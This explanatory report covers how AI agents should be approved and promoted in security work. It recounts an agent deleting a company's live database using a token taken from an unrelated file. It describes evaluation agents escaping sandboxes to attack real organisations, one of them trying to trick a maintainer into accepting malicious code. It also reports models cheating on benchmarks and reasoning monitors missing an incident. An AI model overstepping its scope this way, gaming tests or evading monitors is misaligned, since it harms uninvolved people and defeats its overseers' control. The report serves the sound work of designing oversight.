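Deployers have less time to patch than they used to. Google's subsidiary Mandiant put the average time between a patch and the first known attack at 5 days for flaws first exploited in 2023, down from 63 days in 2018 and 2019. The security company VulnCheck found that about 29% of the flaws newly exploited in 2025 were attacked on or before the day their CVE record appeared. Both figures cover only exploited flaws. Most flaws are never exploited, so the figures don't measure the risk from a typical one.

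Viernickel, a product director at Google, says in Constellation Research's *Google Cloud launches AI cybersecurity agent CodeMender* that developing, testing and approving a patch can take 20 to 70 days. An official quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* put the average time to patch a vulnerability at 491 days in health care and 60 to 90 days in other sectors. An agent that writes a patch in 45 minutes can save only the time people would spend writing it.

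Installing a patch immediately carries its own risk. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) found that between 15% and 24% of the post-release bug fixes it examined in four large operating systems were wrong and had affected users. This figure is only a rough warning, because human programmers wrote those fixes long ago and not every wrong fix causes an outage.

Suppose a patch has probability q of causing an outage that costs B, and testing it first would prevent a share s of such outages. Each day of waiting carries probability p of an attack that costs A. Testing for d days is worthwhile if

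s × q × B > d × p × A

As an invented example, suppose q is 2%, s is one half and B is 100 units, so testing prevents an average loss of 1 unit. If an attack would cause a loss of 1,000 units and has a 0.1% chance of happening each day, waiting adds an expected loss of 1 unit a day, and testing is worthwhile for the hospital only if it takes no more than a day. If attackers start using the flaw and the daily chance rises to 1%, that limit falls to 2.4 hours. Deciding whether to remove human review to save time requires a separate calculation, because review and testing catch different mistakes.

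### CrowdStrike and staged release

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments. An AI-written patch could go wrong in the same way, although this update contained new rules for detecting attacks rather than a patch, and nobody has attributed it to an AI agent.

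CrowdStrike later traced the crash to a mismatch in input values. The new rules used 21, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20, so it tried to read a value that wasn't there. Earlier tests missed the mismatch because they accepted anything in the last position. An automatic validator also had an error and let the update through. CrowdStrike had relied on the validator and on the success of earlier updates of the same kind.

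Another approval would probably not have helped if the approver had seen only the validator's result. Caution on the customers' side didn't help either. They could choose to run an older version of CrowdStrike's main program, but that setting didn't apply to detection rules, so their formal authority over what ran on their computers gave them no real authority over this update.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which stopped it from spreading but didn't repair the computers that had already crashed. Many couldn't start properly to download a fix, so people had to repair them by hand.

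In a staged release, an update goes to a small group of computers first and continues to the rest only if those keep working. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the computers that eventually crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. This works even when nobody knows what the fault is, because the failure of the first computers is enough to stop the release. CrowdStrike later introduced staged releases for this type of update and gave customers more control over when they receive it.

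Staging catches crashes within minutes, but it would miss an error like the one in mruby, which silently produces wrong answers. It also leaves the last group exposed for longer, so a deployer whose SSVC result is Act may want short stages. An agent can safely run much of this process if people have set the size of each stage and the conditions for stopping. It should not be able to skip a stage because its tests passed, since staging is a backup for those tests.

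### PocketOS and irreversible actions

Releasing in stages doesn't protect a deployer whose agent destroys something that exists only once. In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane).

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when its login details didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. To do so, it took an access token from an unrelated file and sent one request to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume turned out to hold the live database and its backups. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

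Customers arrived to collect cars the next morning, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payments, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, according to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and to Crane, as cited in 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

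The agent's instructions prohibited destructive actions unless the user asked for them. When Crane questioned it afterwards, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed. He calls this a confession, but a language model's later explanation isn't a record of what led to the action. The reply does show that the rules were in the agent's instructions and that nothing enforced them.

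Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane created the token to manage web addresses. He says he had no warning that it could also delete data, and that Railway's tokens can't be limited to particular operations. Abdelwahab, who works at Railway, says narrower tokens existed but admits that the process didn't make the right choice obvious. By both accounts, the agent could do far more than its task required.

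People who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a request sent directly by software took effect immediately. Less than two weeks earlier, another customer had asked for help with a deleted volume, and a Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that such deletions were permanent.

A well-designed approval gate could have protected three months of bookings. The agent's request identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers, so a person shown the raw command might have assumed, as the agent did, that the volume belonged to the test system. A useful approval request would have shown that the volume held PocketOS's live database and that deleting it would also delete its backups. Crane wants the host to require a confirmation step that an agent can't complete, such as a text message to the owner. The gate would then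 work whichever tool or token the agent used.

Railway instead made the action reversible. Deletions by software now also wait 48 hours, as does the removal of backups. The delay would have been enough for PocketOS, because Crane noticed within minutes. It would not help a company whose agent slowly fills a database with wrong bookings that nobody notices for a week.

Some organisations respond to such risks by letting their patching agents only observe or recommend, according to *AI needs to show its work before it can fix vulnerabilities*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mondoo. He suggests letting an agent install routine updates on test systems alone but requiring a person to authorise any change to a live database. Every change would come with instructions for reversing it, and the agent would have to rescan the system to prove that the flaw was gone.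 He would also never give an agent working on a test system credentials for the live one. That rule alone would have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, without relying on anyone to judge a request correctly.

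## Exploit testing and the limits of authorisation

Anyone may read Tarnpack's public code, report the flaw and propose a fix. Running an exploit can be lawful or criminal, depending on whose machine it affects. The engineer is doing her job when she sends the crash file to her own test machine, but she may be committing a crime if she sends it to a hospital's website without asking. An agent can't learn from the code whether a test is allowed, because the file and the flaw are the same in both cases. Permission has to come from whoever controls the machine, and neither the agent nor the engineer can give it on the hospital's behalf.

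### What computer-misuse law requires

Under Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits an offence by making a computer do something in order to gain access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. Access is unauthorised if the person is not entitled to control such access and has no consent from anyone who is. The offence does not require damage, theft or a bad motive, so a researcher who breaks into a hospital's website only to warn the hospital could still commit it.

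The British government has promised a legal defence for security researchers. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, published in May 2026, reports that the defence would be too narrow to help most researchers. Campaigners quoted by Computer Weekly want a broader public-interest defence, partly so that defenders can use AI tools as freely as attackers do.

The main US law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises its test as whether someone intentionally accessed a protected computer, without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, and obtained information.

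Both laws depend on what a person knew or intended, so they are hard to apply when an agent picks its own target. If the engineer tells an agent to attack the hospital, her intention is clear, but if she tells it to attack a test machine and it moves on to the hospital's, she never intended that access, and a court can't convict the agent. Alston & Bird (2026) note that a human who knowingly broke in through an unknown vulnerability would be committing a crime, but that the question is more complex when an autonomous agent does it. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) also treats the developer's liability as an open question.

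The closest court ruling concerns an AI shopping assistant. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity because its assistant used Amazon's website for customers against Amazon's wishes. A district court sided with Amazon in March 2026. A central question in the case was whether the customer's consent was enough, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, an appeals court, reversed the decision in August, reasoning that it was "the user who ‘accessed’ Amazon’s computers", not Perplexity (quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026).

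This suggests that in exploit testing, whoever gives the agent its task needs the authorisation. But the ruling may not extend to an agent that works alone for a day and finds its own targets. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) points out that Perplexity's assistant could not operate without a user's direction, and that the user's own browser contacted Amazon. The court also considered only whether Amazon was likely to win.

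### Written rules of engagement

Professional testers avoid much of this uncertainty by agreeing written rules of engagement with the system's owner before they start. Suppose the hospital hires the security firm to find out whether attackers could exploit Tarnpack through its upload page. The rules might read as follows:

- The target is one staging server, identified by its address. Every other machine is out of scope, including any that the server can reach.
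- The agent may upload the crash file up to 20 times. It may not open patient records, even if the test makes this possible.
- The test runs on Tuesday from 6 pm to 10 pm.
- The agent stops and reports if it finds real patient data, reaches a machine that isn't listed or can't complete the task within these rules.
- The hospital's duty administrator can halt the test by telephone without giving a reason. The firm's engineer watches the test and can also halt it.

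Anthropic now asks for several of these things from outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), every prompt should state the targets, permitted actions and network limits, with limits written as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). If the system is misconfigured and an agent finds a working connection, it has reason to discount the description, but the instruction still applies.

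A stop condition also works only if the agent has a way to stop. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes a test in January 2026 in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own task impossible. It tried and failed eight times to end the task, then attacked an outsider's machine.

### Four settings for a test

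How much approval a test needs depends mainly on who it could harm and whether anyone could undo the harm. The table shows a suggested way to divide the choices in four settings, from safest to most dangerous.

| Setting | Needs approval beforehand | A standing permission can cover | Who may widen the scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated copy | The design of the copy and any connection out of it | Any exploit against the copy, repeated as often as necessary | The firm running the copy, within its own machines |
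| Staging system | The list of machines, and any use of real data or shared logins | Repeated tests of an agreed kind at agreed hours | The system's owner |
| Live system of the same owner | Each exploit, its timing and a plan for recovery | Harmless checks, such as reading a version number | A named person whom the owner has authorised and who knows what depends on the system |
| A third party's system | Everything, from that third party | Only what the third party has agreed to, for example in a published reward programme | Only the third party |

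In an isolated copy of a system, the worst likely result is a broken machine that the firm can rebuild. Approving each exploit there would add almost no protection, but someone must check that the copy is isolated. A staging system is riskier than it looks because it often shares logins or storage with the live one, as PocketOS discovered. On a live system, a successful test could interrupt patient care or irreversibly expose records.

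At the last level, even the testing company's chief executive has no more right than the agent to authorise an attack on somebody else's server. The same limit can apply to a client. If the hospital rents space from a hosting company, its consent may cover its own website but not the host's other machines.

If an agent recommends adding a second server to the test, the recommendation should go to that server's owner, and the agent should treat silence as a refusal. Owners can also withdraw consent. Jones Day cites an earlier Ninth Circuit case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which held that a platform could revoke an outside company's access even though the platform's users had agreed to it.

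### How testing went out of scope in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, all disclosed that agents had gone outside the scope of a security test. The agents were supposed to attack practice targets but acted against people or organisations that had not consented.

OpenAI had permitted its agents to attack the targets in ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit vulnerabilities. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to keep them off the public internet. In July, agents broke out and compromised parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, apparently to find answers to their tasks.

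Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI received its own alert on 19 July and found the connection the next day.

OpenAI's staff could have intervened earlier. On 27 June, an alert led them to an ExploitGym run in which agents were misusing an internal service, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after another alert, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents were on the public internet a day later.

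Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some early signals. The warnings were surely less clear at the time, but pausing the evaluation would only have delayed it.

OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds. High-risk tests are no longer allowed direct or indirect internet access, and other research gets live access only case by case. A new protocol will set out who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart.

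OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that its models had permission to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional computer network. The prompts said that there was no internet access but set no limits on where to look. The internet was available because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. In six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

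The earliest of these incidents dated from April, and the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, stressed in a letter that it went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all cyber evaluations that day and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it had reached by the end of the month had not detected the intrusions either. Anthropic did not find the January incident involving Opus 4.6 until August.

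Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If Anthropic had read a random 1% of the transcripts, it would have had only a 6% chance of seeing any of the six. Checking the network connection before the tests began would have been much more effective.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) revises that account and finds that the models disregarded evidence that their targets were real and pursued the task recklessly. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that one target was a real company. It in effect authorised itself to proceed by assuming that the company was in scope, because the test machine could reach it and it had the same name as the fictional target.

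Cyber evaluations of Anthropic's unreleased models now run without internet access by default, and evaluators should verify that access is off before each evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator must first determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope. A monitor should end any such run and alert a person. Anthropic has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

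AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions, aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. AISI had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It had not told the agents to avoid using the connection for anything else. In the most serious case, an agent tried to trick the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused it, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the actions.

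AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) went out of scope, but this isn't a reliable estimate of how often the model would do so elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because some later agents reused accounts and files left behind by an earlier one.

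Unlike many reviewers of agents, the maintainer had a real choice and no stake in the agent finishing its task. But AISI acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance separated failure from success. It would be unfair to rely on such vigilance in future, since the maintainer never agreed to be part of the test. AISI will now require a justification each time it grants internet access, and is introducing monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions during a run.

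Impossible or apparently impossible tasks contributed to all three organisations' incidents. OpenAI lists them among the causes, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had broken its own target, and some of AISI's prompts wrongly implied that there was no permitted solution. Anthropic and AISI now want evaluators to confirm beforehand that an agent can complete the task within its scope. Approval of any exploit test should include this check, because an agent that can't succeed within the rules may look for a way around them.

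### Step-by-step approval or a technical boundary

Some testers object that approving every step would make exploit testing useless, and for large evaluations they are right. If each of Anthropic's 141,006 runs produced only ten requests, and each request took a minute to review, the reviews would take 23,500 hours, or about 13 years of full-time work. Approval fatigue would make many of those reviews worthless. Reviewers' refusals would also distort the results, because these evaluations are meant to measure what a model can do by itself.

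The objection is much weaker for a single test on a live system. Twenty requests at a minute each would take the hospital's administrator 20 minutes, which is not much time to spend to avoid interrupting patient care.

The opposite view is that a secure technical boundary makes human approval unnecessary. SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* quotes Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck, who argues that "authorization has to live in the infrastructure", not in the model's reading of its situation. Anthropic's incidents support him, since the company believes none of the four would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended.

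Written limits alone are not enough. Anthropic built a simulated task whose only solution lay outside the stated scope, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts. For the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the figure was roughly 30%. Anthropic cautions that models may behave differently on real systems. Limits still have some effect. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 continued it much less often.

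However, OpenAI did have a technical boundary, and its agents got through it by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. AISI's test needed a connection to the internet, and a site that supplies tools may also let an agent contact the people who use it. More precise network controls could reduce that risk, but they can't establish that a server's owner has consented to the test. If someone enters the wrong address in the list of targets, the controls will let the agent attack a stranger's server.

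A second safeguard helps most when it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the first. If a boundary fails in one run out of 1,000 and a monitor independently misses 10% of those failures, an agent gets past both in one run out of 10,000. But Anthropic found that monitors that read the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Checking each connection against the list of approved targets would avoid that problem.

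For most exploit tests, the owner should therefore approve the scope once, and software should enforce it and stop the run if the agent goes outside it. The security firm's agent could then run the Tarnpack file 10,000 times on an isolated copy without asking anyone. If it tried to contact an unlisted machine, the software would end the test, and the engineer would need permission from that machine's owner before adding it to the scope.

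## When growing capability should move an agent from advisory to decisional status

An owner who approves the scope of an exploit test gives the agent decisional status over every step within that scope. As agents improve, companies may want to give them the same status over other security decisions, such as closing reports, installing updates or cutting an infected computer off the network. The economic argument for this is that a better agent makes fewer errors, so each review prevents less harm but still takes time and money. Review should therefore end once it costs more than it saves.

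Security executives at RSAC, a large industry conference, disagreed in March 2026 about whether to keep a human in the loop, IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* reports. Francis deSouza of Google Cloud said that doing so was "just too slow" for many defences against an attacking agent. Emma Smith, Vodafone's security chief, doubted that it could work at scale in the long term, and PayPal's Shaun Khalfan said his company had already dropped it for some high-confidence uses. Erez Yalon of the security company Checkmarx replied that many organisations' security is not mature enough to support hiring more staff, let alone handing control to AI. David Boda of Nationwide Building Society would not let an agent lead his defence today, but considers it his job to make that possible later.

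### The break-even point

Let qA be the agent's error rate without review and qH the error rate that remains with review. L is the loss per error, k the cost of each hour of delay, d the delay in hours and c the reviewer's cost per case. A company should remove review if

(qA − qH) × L < k × d + c

The left side is the loss that review prevents, and the right side is what review costs. Suppose review leaves an error rate of 0.5%, takes 24 hours at $100 an hour and costs $150 in staff time:

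| Agent's error rate | Loss per error | Loss that review prevents | Cost of review | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $200,000 | $3,000 | $2,550 | Keep review |
| 1.5% | $200,000 | $2,000 | $2,550 | Remove review |
| 1.5% | $2 million | $20,000 | $2,550 | Keep review |

With a loss of $200,000, the break-even error rate is about 1.8%. With a loss of $2 million, it is about 0.6%.

Nearly all the cost of review in this example comes from waiting. If the company hired enough reviewers to answer within two hours, each review would cost $350 instead of $2,550. At an error rate of 1.5%, the average cost per case, including errors, would be $3,550 with slow review, $3,000 without review and $1,350 with fast review. A company that compared only slow review with no review would drop review, even though fast review would cost the least.

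Using the average loss can also lead to the wrong decision. Suppose an error would cost $20,000 in 90% of cases and $1.82 million in the other 10%. The average is still $200,000, so under the formula the company should remove review at an error rate of 1.5%. But for every 100 cases, removing all review costs $300,000 and keeping all of it costs $355,000, while reviewing only the ten large cases costs $143,500. The company should therefore promote the agent for one class of decisions at a time, if someone can tell the classes apart beforehand.

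The formula may explain some of the disagreement at RSAC. During an attack, each hour of delay might cost $50,000, while wrongly disconnecting a laptop might cost $2,000. Waiting half an hour for approval would then cost $25,000, far more than it would save even if the agent were always wrong. Both sides could be right, because Boda's refusal to let an agent lead the whole defence concerns decisions with much larger losses.

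### Success half the time

The formula requires the agent's error rate on the actual decision, which headline measures of capability don't provide. The best known of these measures is the time horizon from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent is expected to succeed with a given reliability.

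The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, a second-hand source, gives the 80% horizon as only 3 hours and 6 minutes. Requiring success 80% of the time instead of 50% therefore shortens the tasks the model can handle by a factor of at least five.

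An 80% success rate is still far below the 98% that the hypothetical company needs. METR estimates horizons with a logistic curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. Fitting such a curve to the two published points would put the 98% horizon at roughly ten minutes, or less if the true 50% horizon is above 16 hours. This is a crude extrapolation, and newer models probably do better. Some failures are also harmless because they are obvious; nobody installs a patch that doesn't compile. A company should count only the errors that would take effect, which may be much rarer than failures on a benchmark.

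Horizons also vary with the kind of work. They are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks, partly because models perceive screens poorly (METR, 2026). A model's horizon also depends on how the evaluator treats cheating. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. The Decoder reports that the model's horizon was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted its cheating attempts.

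METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added more open-ended work. It describes rapid improvement overall, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports weaker results where success is hard to check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. In security, this suggests giving agents decisional status first for questions such as whether a crash is reproducible, and much later for questions such as how long an embargo should last.

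### Skill and staying in scope

An agent can do its task well and still do something nobody authorised. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which Britain's AISI tested this. A supply-chain attack puts malicious code into software that the real target uses.

AISI gave models hard security challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and an internet connection seemed to be open by accident. Other AI models simulated the network and every tool, so no attack reached a real system. AISI also switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block cyberattacks. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not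 to* (2026).

Clearer instructions greatly reduced the attacks. In the ten scenarios that had provoked the most attacks in early testing, Astra attacked in 26 of 50 runs. When AISI added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, Astra attacked in 4 of 49 runs (8%). Souly and colleagues suspect that Astra sometimes attacked because it recognised the simulation, and OpenAI's classifiers would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. The 29.2% figure therefore isn't an estimate of how often Astra attacks outsiders in ordinary use.

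OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. When given a difficult or impossible task, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its scope 48.2% of the time and Astra 0.0%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI concludes that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. But OpenAI also warns, in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. AISI's simulation illustrates this, since Astra had many violations there despite having none in OpenAI's evaluation.

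Greater skill doesn't seem to remove the problem either. The Decoder reports that in separate AISI tests, all five models broke the rules of security challenges in some runs. The rates were 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no clear decline between releases.

A company should therefore keep a separate record of scope violations. If an agent has a 0.1% chance per task of leaving its scope and causing a $5 million loss, the expected loss is $5,000 per task, about twice what the hypothetical company saves by removing review. Reviewing only the agent's final answer wouldn't prevent this loss, because an agent can attack someone while working on its recommendation. Even an agent that only advises needs the technical limits that keep an exploit test in scope.

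### What accuracy can't settle

Even an agent that predicts perfectly whether an exploit will work needs the system owner's permission to run it. The owner can consider the agent's accuracy when deciding whether to delegate that decision, but nobody else can infer permission from accuracy.

Some decisions have no correct answer, so no error rate can be calculated for them. The choice between the strict and the tolerant Tarnpack patch, for example, depends on what the maintainers want their software to do. The agent can learn to predict their choice from past cases, but they may want to change their policy, and an agent that decides from past approvals would keep applying the old one.

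The formula also doesn't account for who bears the losses. If the security firm publishes a flaw too early, it might lose a $200,000 contract while hospitals lose $1.8 million. With an agent that is wrong 1.5% of the time, the firm would remove review if it counted only its own loss, but would keep it if it counted everyone's. The people who would bear most of the loss therefore need some say in the decision, for example through a contract or a regulator. Where the law requires meaningful human involvement, a favourable cost calculation doesn't remove that duty.

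### How many error-free cases are enough?

If an agent has error rate q, the chance that it gets n independent cases right in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives a 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate of about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 cases without an error. The invented company only needs to show that the rate is below its break-even point, which takes about 170 error-free cases for a loss of $200,000 and about 480 for a loss of $2 million.

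These numbers are for ideal conditions. The requirement for 0.1% rises quickly when conditions are worse:

| What happened | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| No failures among independent cases | 3,000 |
| One failure | About 4,700 |
| No failures found, but checkers notice only 60% of errors | 5,000 |
| No failures, but cases come in groups of 30 with a correlation of 0.1 | About 11,700 |

The last row uses the standard correction for clustered samples. Thirty reports about the same program count as fewer than thirty independent tests, because one misunderstanding of how the program works could make the agent wrong about all of them. If the agent has never failed, the company can't measure from its record how correlated errors about the same program are, so it has to assume a value.

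The bound on the error rate applies only to cases drawn from the same source as the test, but attackers deliberately choose the cases they send. An attacker who finds one kind of malicious file that the agent classifies as harmless can send it every day. The company needs people to search for such files before promoting the agent, but even if they find none, the search doesn't give a bound on the error rate.

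Updates may also make the record out of date. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time to break into a well-defended simulated company network built by AISI, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in during every completed run. The newer models were better at the task, but an update that changes behaviour this much could also introduce new errors. If a company handles 20 cases a day and its supplier replaces the model every 40 working days, it collects 800 cases per model. Even a perfect record would only show that the error rate is below about 0.4%.

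The company could instead keep the old model, or run the new one on 3,000 stored cases in an afternoon. It must keep those cases secret from the supplier, because a model trained on them could repeat the answers. It also can't keep testing versions until one passes. If ten versions each have a true error rate of 0.1%, there is about a 40% chance that at least one gets through 3,000 cases without a failure.

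### Agreement with people as the test

Randall Degges of the software security company Snyk offered a simpler test at RSAC. He told IT Brew that companies should log every decision the AI makes, have a person check whether they would have decided the same way, and calculate a score. As the score approaches 100%, people become confident enough to remove the human.

This test is practical because it gives a result before anyone knows how each case turned out. It would also show when an agent is plainly not ready. But a high score can hide serious errors. Suppose 100 of 10,000 security alerts are real attacks. An agent that dismisses every alert agrees with a perfect reviewer 99% of the time but misses every attack.

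Human reviewers also make mistakes. If reviewers choosing between two options are wrong in 2% of cases and the agent disagrees with them in 2%, the agent's error rate could be anything from 0% to 4%. It would be 0% if the agent was right in every disagreement, and 4% if it was wrong in every disagreement, because it would then also have repeated all the reviewers' errors.

As agents become more accurate than people, the agreement score can rank a worse agent higher. If people are wrong 5% of the time and an agent makes independent errors 1% of the time, the agent agrees with them in about 94% of cases. Another agent that copies every human decision, including the mistakes, scores 100% but makes five times as many errors.

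Agreement is therefore useful for finding cases to investigate. The company should hide the agent's answer from the people who judge each case, calculate agreement separately for attacks and false alarms, and have someone else investigate the disagreements. It should also investigate some cases where the agent and the human agreed, since both may be wrong. Smith's preference at RSAC for controls that a company "can prove over time" fits this slower method better than a single score.

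### Three precedents from medicine

Regulators have already had to decide when medical software may act without a doctor. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a device that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness. It was the first device authorised to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. The patient's regular doctor receives an instruction either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to repeat the screening in 12 months.

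The supporting trial recruited 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites. IDx-DR correctly identified 87.4% of those who had more than mild retinopathy and 89.5% of those who didn't. It missed about one case in eight, which would be unacceptable for many decisions. But about half of people with diabetes weren't seeing an eye doctor every year, so the alternative was often no examination. The regulator accepted this error rate for a limited decision with a second chance to catch mistakes. The device answers one question, specialists examine the people it refers, and most others are screened again a year later.

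The MASAI trial in Sweden tested AI as support for radiologists, though people sometimes take it as evidence that AI can replace them. It randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening supported by AI. In the AI group, software sent most mammograms to one radiologist and those with the highest risk to two, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

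In the MASAI trial, screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the standard group, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. In the final results, published in 2026, cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 in the standard group). The AI had decisional status over whether a second radiologist read a mammogram, but at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. The trial therefore supports directing human attention to the riskiest cases, but it can't show what would happen if nobody looked at the rest.

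In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic could renew routine prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. Physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the system could renew prescriptions in that class without a physician's prior approval. The pilot excluded controlled substances.

This is a clear example of promotion by evidence, with a separate count for each class. But 250 renewals without an error would show only that the error rate is below about 1.2%, so 100,000 later renewals could include up to 1,200 errors. Serious drug interactions may be much rarer than that and still matter. A physician had already prescribed each medicine once, which lowers the risk, but the patient's health may have changed since. The initial reviews can detect a system that is often wrong, but finding rare errors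 requires continued checks after promotion.

### Promotion in stages

A company can collect evidence at little risk by giving the agent authority gradually. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines five levels for this. At A0 an agent only observes, and at A1 it can analyse and recommend. At A2 it can carry out a consequential action after approval, at A3 it can act alone within set limits, and at A4 it can also pass limited authority to other agents. The framework treats permission for a particular action separately from these levels, so an agent at A3 may be allowed to install updates alone but not to delete a database.

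Suppose a hospital wants an agent to install routine software updates. It could proceed as follows:

| Stage | What the agent does | What the hospital needs before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Records what it would install, without anyone seeing it | Error rates for the agent and for staff on the same updates |
| Approval | Recommends updates and installs those that an administrator approves | Enough error-free recommendations, and a known hit rate for the administrator |
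| Veto | Installs an update after a set period unless an administrator objects | Proof that staff can reverse an update quickly |
| Limited authority | Updates office computers alone, a few at a time | Continued random checks and no scope violations |
| Wider authority | Updates another class of computers | The same evidence for that class |

Only reversible actions should go through the veto stage, because the update goes ahead by default if the administrator is absent. For an irreversible action, the hospital should keep requiring approval until it has enough evidence to drop that requirement deliberately.

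Intermediate stages have their own risk. In *Defining AI-Native Systems*, Tan (2026) considers partial automation the worst arrangement for driving. The car drives well enough that people trust it, but the driver still has to take over when it fails, and pays less attention as the car improves. Tan presents this as a lesson from the industry and doesn't test it, but it fits the experiments in which people approved dangerous commands. The hospital should therefore set a date to end the veto stage by either promoting the agent or going back to requiring approval, so that a tired administrator doesn't become the permanent safeguard.

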